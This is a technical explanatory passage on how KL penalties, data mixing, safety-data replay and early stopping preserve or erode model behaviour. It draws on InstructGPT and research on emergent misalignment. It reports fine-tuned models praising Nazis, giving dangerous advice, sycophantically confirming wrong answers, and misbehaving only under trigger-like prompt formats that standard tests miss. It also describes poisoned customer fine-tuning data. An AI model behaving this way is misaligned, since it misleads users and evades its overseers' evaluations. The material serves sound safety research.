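Developers who don't use a KL penalty may still use other anchors. *Kimi K2* adds a PTX loss, for example, and GLM-5's developers used earlier checkpoints to recover abilities lost between stages of reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues tested their models every 100 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, which is a form of early stopping. Because that benchmark tests the skill they were training, it would not have detected a decline in an unrelated skill, such as French.

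## What anchoring does to truthfulness and safety

Anchoring preserves the faults of the pretraining data or reference policy along with the strengths. Models learn French and arithmetic from pretraining text, but that text also contains the myths and prejudices that preference training is supposed to suppress. In InstructGPT, the pretraining term that restored benchmark scores also made the models somewhat less truthful.

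### Truthfulness in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that are designed to draw out common falsehoods. The basic prompt contains six example questions with answers. A second version adds an instruction to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Models trained for the task classified each answer as true or not.

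| Model size | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Examples | 31.2% | 54.6% | 29.7% | None |
| 6 billion | Examples | 22.0% | 58.6% | 47.6% | 70% |
| 175 billion | Examples | 28.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 91% |
| 1.3 billion | Instruction and examples | 33.5% | 80.7% | 32.2% | None |
| 6 billion | Instruction and examples | 34.8% | 76.0% | 49.4% | 35% |
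| 175 billion | Instruction and examples | 43.8% | 94.4% | 61.0% | 34% |

Preference training made every model more truthful, but the pretraining term removed some or all of the gain. The smallest model lost all of its gain. The largest kept nearly all of its gain with the basic prompt but only a third with the added instruction.

That last drop matters, even though a model can lose points just by declining to answer less often ("I have no comment" counts as true). PPO-ptx gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with 6% for PPO. The share of answers that were both true and informative also fell, from 58.8% to 31.5%.

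The examples in the prompt seem to matter. The largest PPO-ptx model scored 81.5% with the instruction alone and 61.0% with the examples added. Adding the examples also lowered GPT-3's score, but it raised PPO's. PPO-ptx may have recovered GPT-3's tendency to continue a pattern of confident answers instead of following the instruction above it. The pretraining term also had its largest effect on DROP when the prompt contained worked examples, though there the effect was beneficial. The pattern is less clear at 6 billion parameters, where adding the examples lowered all three models' scores.

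Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why the smallest model did so badly. It may have had too little capacity. A large model can learn to repeat a myth when continuing a web page and deny it when answering a question, but a small one may have to use much the same weights for both, so restoring its predictions of web text also restores its old answers. Another possibility is that γ, which was the same for all three sizes, was too high for the smallest. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

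Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judges overstated PPO's gains, so the table may also overstate how much the pretraining term reduced those gains. Human raters found smaller improvements over GPT-3 but, like the automatic judges, rated the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

InstructGPT still improved on customer tasks such as summarization, the kinds of prompts that the reward covered. It made up information missing from the source text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

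### Bias and toxicity

The bias tests give a model two sentences that differ in one detail. In Winogender, for example, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. CrowS-Pairs makes similar comparisons, such as between the names Carl and Jerome. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's relative probabilities for the two sentences, the score is their entropy,

$$H = -p_1 \log_2 p_1 - p_2 \log_2 p_2$$

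An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.72 and complete certainty has 0, so higher entropy counts as less bias. For the toxicity test, the models continued 5,000 sentence openings, and an automatic service gave higher scores to more toxic continuations. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Measure | Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
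|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender entropy | None | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Winogender entropy | Be respectful | 0.796 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | None | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | Be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |
| Toxicity | None | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity | Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity | Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

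Without an instruction, PPO-ptx returned almost exactly to GPT-3's entropy on both tests, and the same happened at the two smaller sizes. By this measure the pretraining term helped, because PPO alone had made the models look more biased. But entropy is a crude measure of bias, since a model that always chose the anti-stereotypical sentence would score 0, the same as one that always chose the stereotypical sentence. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the instructed models had become more certain of their answers, whether or not those answers were stereotyped.

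PPO-ptx stayed less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, probably because an instruction resembles the customer requests that the reward covers, while a sentence with no instruction resembles the web text that the pretraining term trains on. The pretraining term also didn't stop the model from obeying harmful instructions, since PPO-ptx was far more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

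Ouyang and colleagues warn that their method may bring back bad behaviour present in the pretraining data, and they suggest filtering toxic content out of that data. Filtering would not solve the problem with TruthfulQA, because a polite page can still contain the false claim that coughing stops heart attacks. A KL penalty toward GPT-3 on the same pages wouldn't solve it either, because GPT-3 has learned the same myths.

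Developers could also change the original corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* varied how pretraining text described AI and found that the effects on the model's behaviour lasted through post-training and through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. If good habits from pretraining are this durable, anchoring to the pretrained model would preserve fewer faults.

### When alignment is the thing to preserve

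In the cases so far, preference training caused the damage. But a developer or customer may fine-tune a model again after it has been aligned, and it can then lose its alignment. The aligned model is the natural reference policy for this later fine-tuning. However, as with French, a penalty for diverging from it directly preserves its behaviour only on the inputs where the developer computes the penalty.

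One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment can be seen as a kind of forgetting, because the model loses restraints it learned in post-training.

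The effect varies a lot between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Only two became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful medical or legal advice has a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code, so researchers can study the problem in smaller models too.

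Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to learn to give bad advice on medicine while behaving normally elsewhere, as a stand-in for any case where a behaviour is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. They had about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers to protect the model's general alignment, and they compared several ways of using them:

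- Mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight.
- A KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the examples.
- A penalty for changing the model's internal activations on the examples.
- Removing the part of each update that conflicts with the gradient on the examples.
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.
- Two variants of LoRA, which restrict the directions in which the weights can move.

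For each method, they plotted how well the model learned the medical task against how often it gave aligned answers to general questions. Varying a method's strength traces a curve, and better methods have curves closer to the corner where both scores are high. With every method, raising one score lowered the other. The KL penalty and DPO had the best curves. Plain mixing slightly reduced general alignment, and giving the mixed-in examples more weight improved it only by making the model worse at the medical task.

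The KL penalty and mixing used the same examples, so their results differed because of what each method trained the model to match. Azarbal and colleagues explain that the model had not written the example answers, so mixing taught it the quirks of that dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. Some of the answers were also not very good, because the dataset had marked them as preferred only over worse ones. Azarbal and colleagues did not run a fairer comparison, which would mix in answers sampled from the original model.

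A different method did best in their second experiment. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisors, with many prompts where the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the model learned to agree and began confirming wrong answers on other topics. To counter this, they used examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. Removing conflicting parts of the update gave the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty, and the KL penalty also looked promising, but results varied widely across six random seeds, so the ranking is uncertain.

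Coverage mattered in both experiments. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy task in which a model assigned colours to points, following a rule that depended on a trigger word. When they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy on little beyond that word. With five words, the improvement began to spread, but it hardly ever spread from words about negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions.

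### A penalty on the task's own prompts

A developer without alignment examples can still compute the KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests this penalty on Qwen 2.5 models, using four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and compares it with interleaving, which adds 5% ordinary instruction data to the training set.

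They also tried choosing the added data more carefully. For each candidate answer, they computed its average loss per token under the aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and under several deliberately misaligned ones, $L_{\text{mis}}$. They ranked the candidates by

$$\frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a constant that stops very small losses from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the answer surprising, so training on it should push against misalignment. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the team removed them. They call the result Interleaving++.

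The table shows averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how well the model learned the harmful behaviour it was trained on, which tests whether the defence blocks learning.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
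| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty protected the model's answers to general questions even though it was applied only to the narrow training prompts, so much of the protection can spread to other prompts through shared weights. However, the model learned only about half as much of the trained behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that Interleaving++ is the best method overall, but their results for the 32-billion-parameter model support this less clearly. Misalignment in that model averaged 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with Interleaving++, although the penalty again reduced learning much more. Each figure comes from a single run.

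The penalty also interfered with some harmless tasks. One was an invented arithmetic exercise in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with swapped operators, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached no more than 1% on any of them. On questions in Faroese, however, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The original model's predictions were probably much more confident about the meaning of a plus sign than about answers in Faroese, so the penalty resisted the first change far more than the second.

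A follow-up measured the trade-off at several strengths. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) trained a Qwen model on malicious responses and varied the KL coefficient:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers | Change in fidelity to the training data, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |

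The paper's own method penalizes drift along a single internal direction associated with the unwanted trait, and only when the drift leaves a permitted range. This reduced misalignment to 6.5% with no loss of fidelity. The method is more selective than a KL penalty, but the developer must know in advance which trait to watch for.

The protection a KL penalty provides may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained with the penalty became broadly misaligned after very little further training without it. A customer who fine-tunes such a model could therefore undo the protection by accident.

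### What the safety data teaches

Replaying safety data has its own weakness, because the model learns whatever that data contains. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and medical questions, and replaced 10% of the training examples with safety data from different sources. The table shows how often two of the models then gave harmful responses to risky requests.

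| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| BeaverTails, a public safety dataset | 31.60% | 14.01% |
| Aegis, another public safety dataset | 3.62% | 2.53% |
| The model's original alignment data | Not public | 0.60% |
| The model's own answers, revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Adding BeaverTails made both models far more harmful than adding no safety data. Fang and colleagues think public datasets did poorly because they weren't checked carefully and covered too narrow a range of topics. In their method, the model writes risky requests and answers them itself, so the training targets come from what it learned in earlier training.

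Those answers also have faults. Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid description of a murder scene, supposedly for a crime novel, and then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues used a second model to find unsafe answers and replaced them with safer ones, which worked better than deleting them. OLMo 2 ended up slightly safer than it did with its original alignment data. An anchor can therefore improve on the model it starts from, but only if its target is a corrected version of that model's behaviour.

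Even good safety data can fail to keep a model safe when much of the other fine-tuning data is harmful. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) imagined a customer who slips harmful examples into a fine-tuning set of 1,000. With 100 safety examples mixed in, a small Gemma model gave harmful responses 3.1% of the time when 5% of the customer's data was harmful, but 37.5% of the time when 25% was.

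Yi and colleagues found that the two objectives pulled in different directions. If $u$ is the gradient on the customer's data and $s$ the gradient on the safety data, the two were almost perpendicular when the customer's data was clean and increasingly opposed as it became more harmful. When they conflict, SafeGrad replaces the customer's gradient with

$$u - \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is (0, 1) and the customer's is (3, −1), this leaves (3, 0), so the model keeps learning the customer's task without moving against the safety objective. SafeGrad also replaces next-token prediction on the safety examples with a forward KL from the original model. With both changes, the rate of harmful responses stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at every level of contamination, and accuracy on the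 customer's task fell by less than one point on average. Because SafeGrad changes both the gradient and the target, comparing it with simple mixing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Early stopping needs no safety data for training, and it often works. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last safe checkpoint had learned 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to unrelated questions got worse.

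A checkpoint that passes a test may still be damaged. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, but the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted the prompts about as well as a version trained on secure code.

Mixing in good data can hide the problem in a similar way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when the team added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer as a Python string, the model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

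The same thing happened with recipes. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous fish recipes behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. As with French, the behaviour depends on the prompt, so the good examples don't remove the bad behaviour on prompts that resemble the bad data.

Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it looks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct answers could suppress misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the answers came from a different domain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found equally fast repairs, but attributed them largely to differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths matched, models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour as the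 training data changed.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a much larger repair by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions and fell to 0.41% with the Python formatting, so the repair also removed most of the misbehaviour that standard questions had missed. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts.
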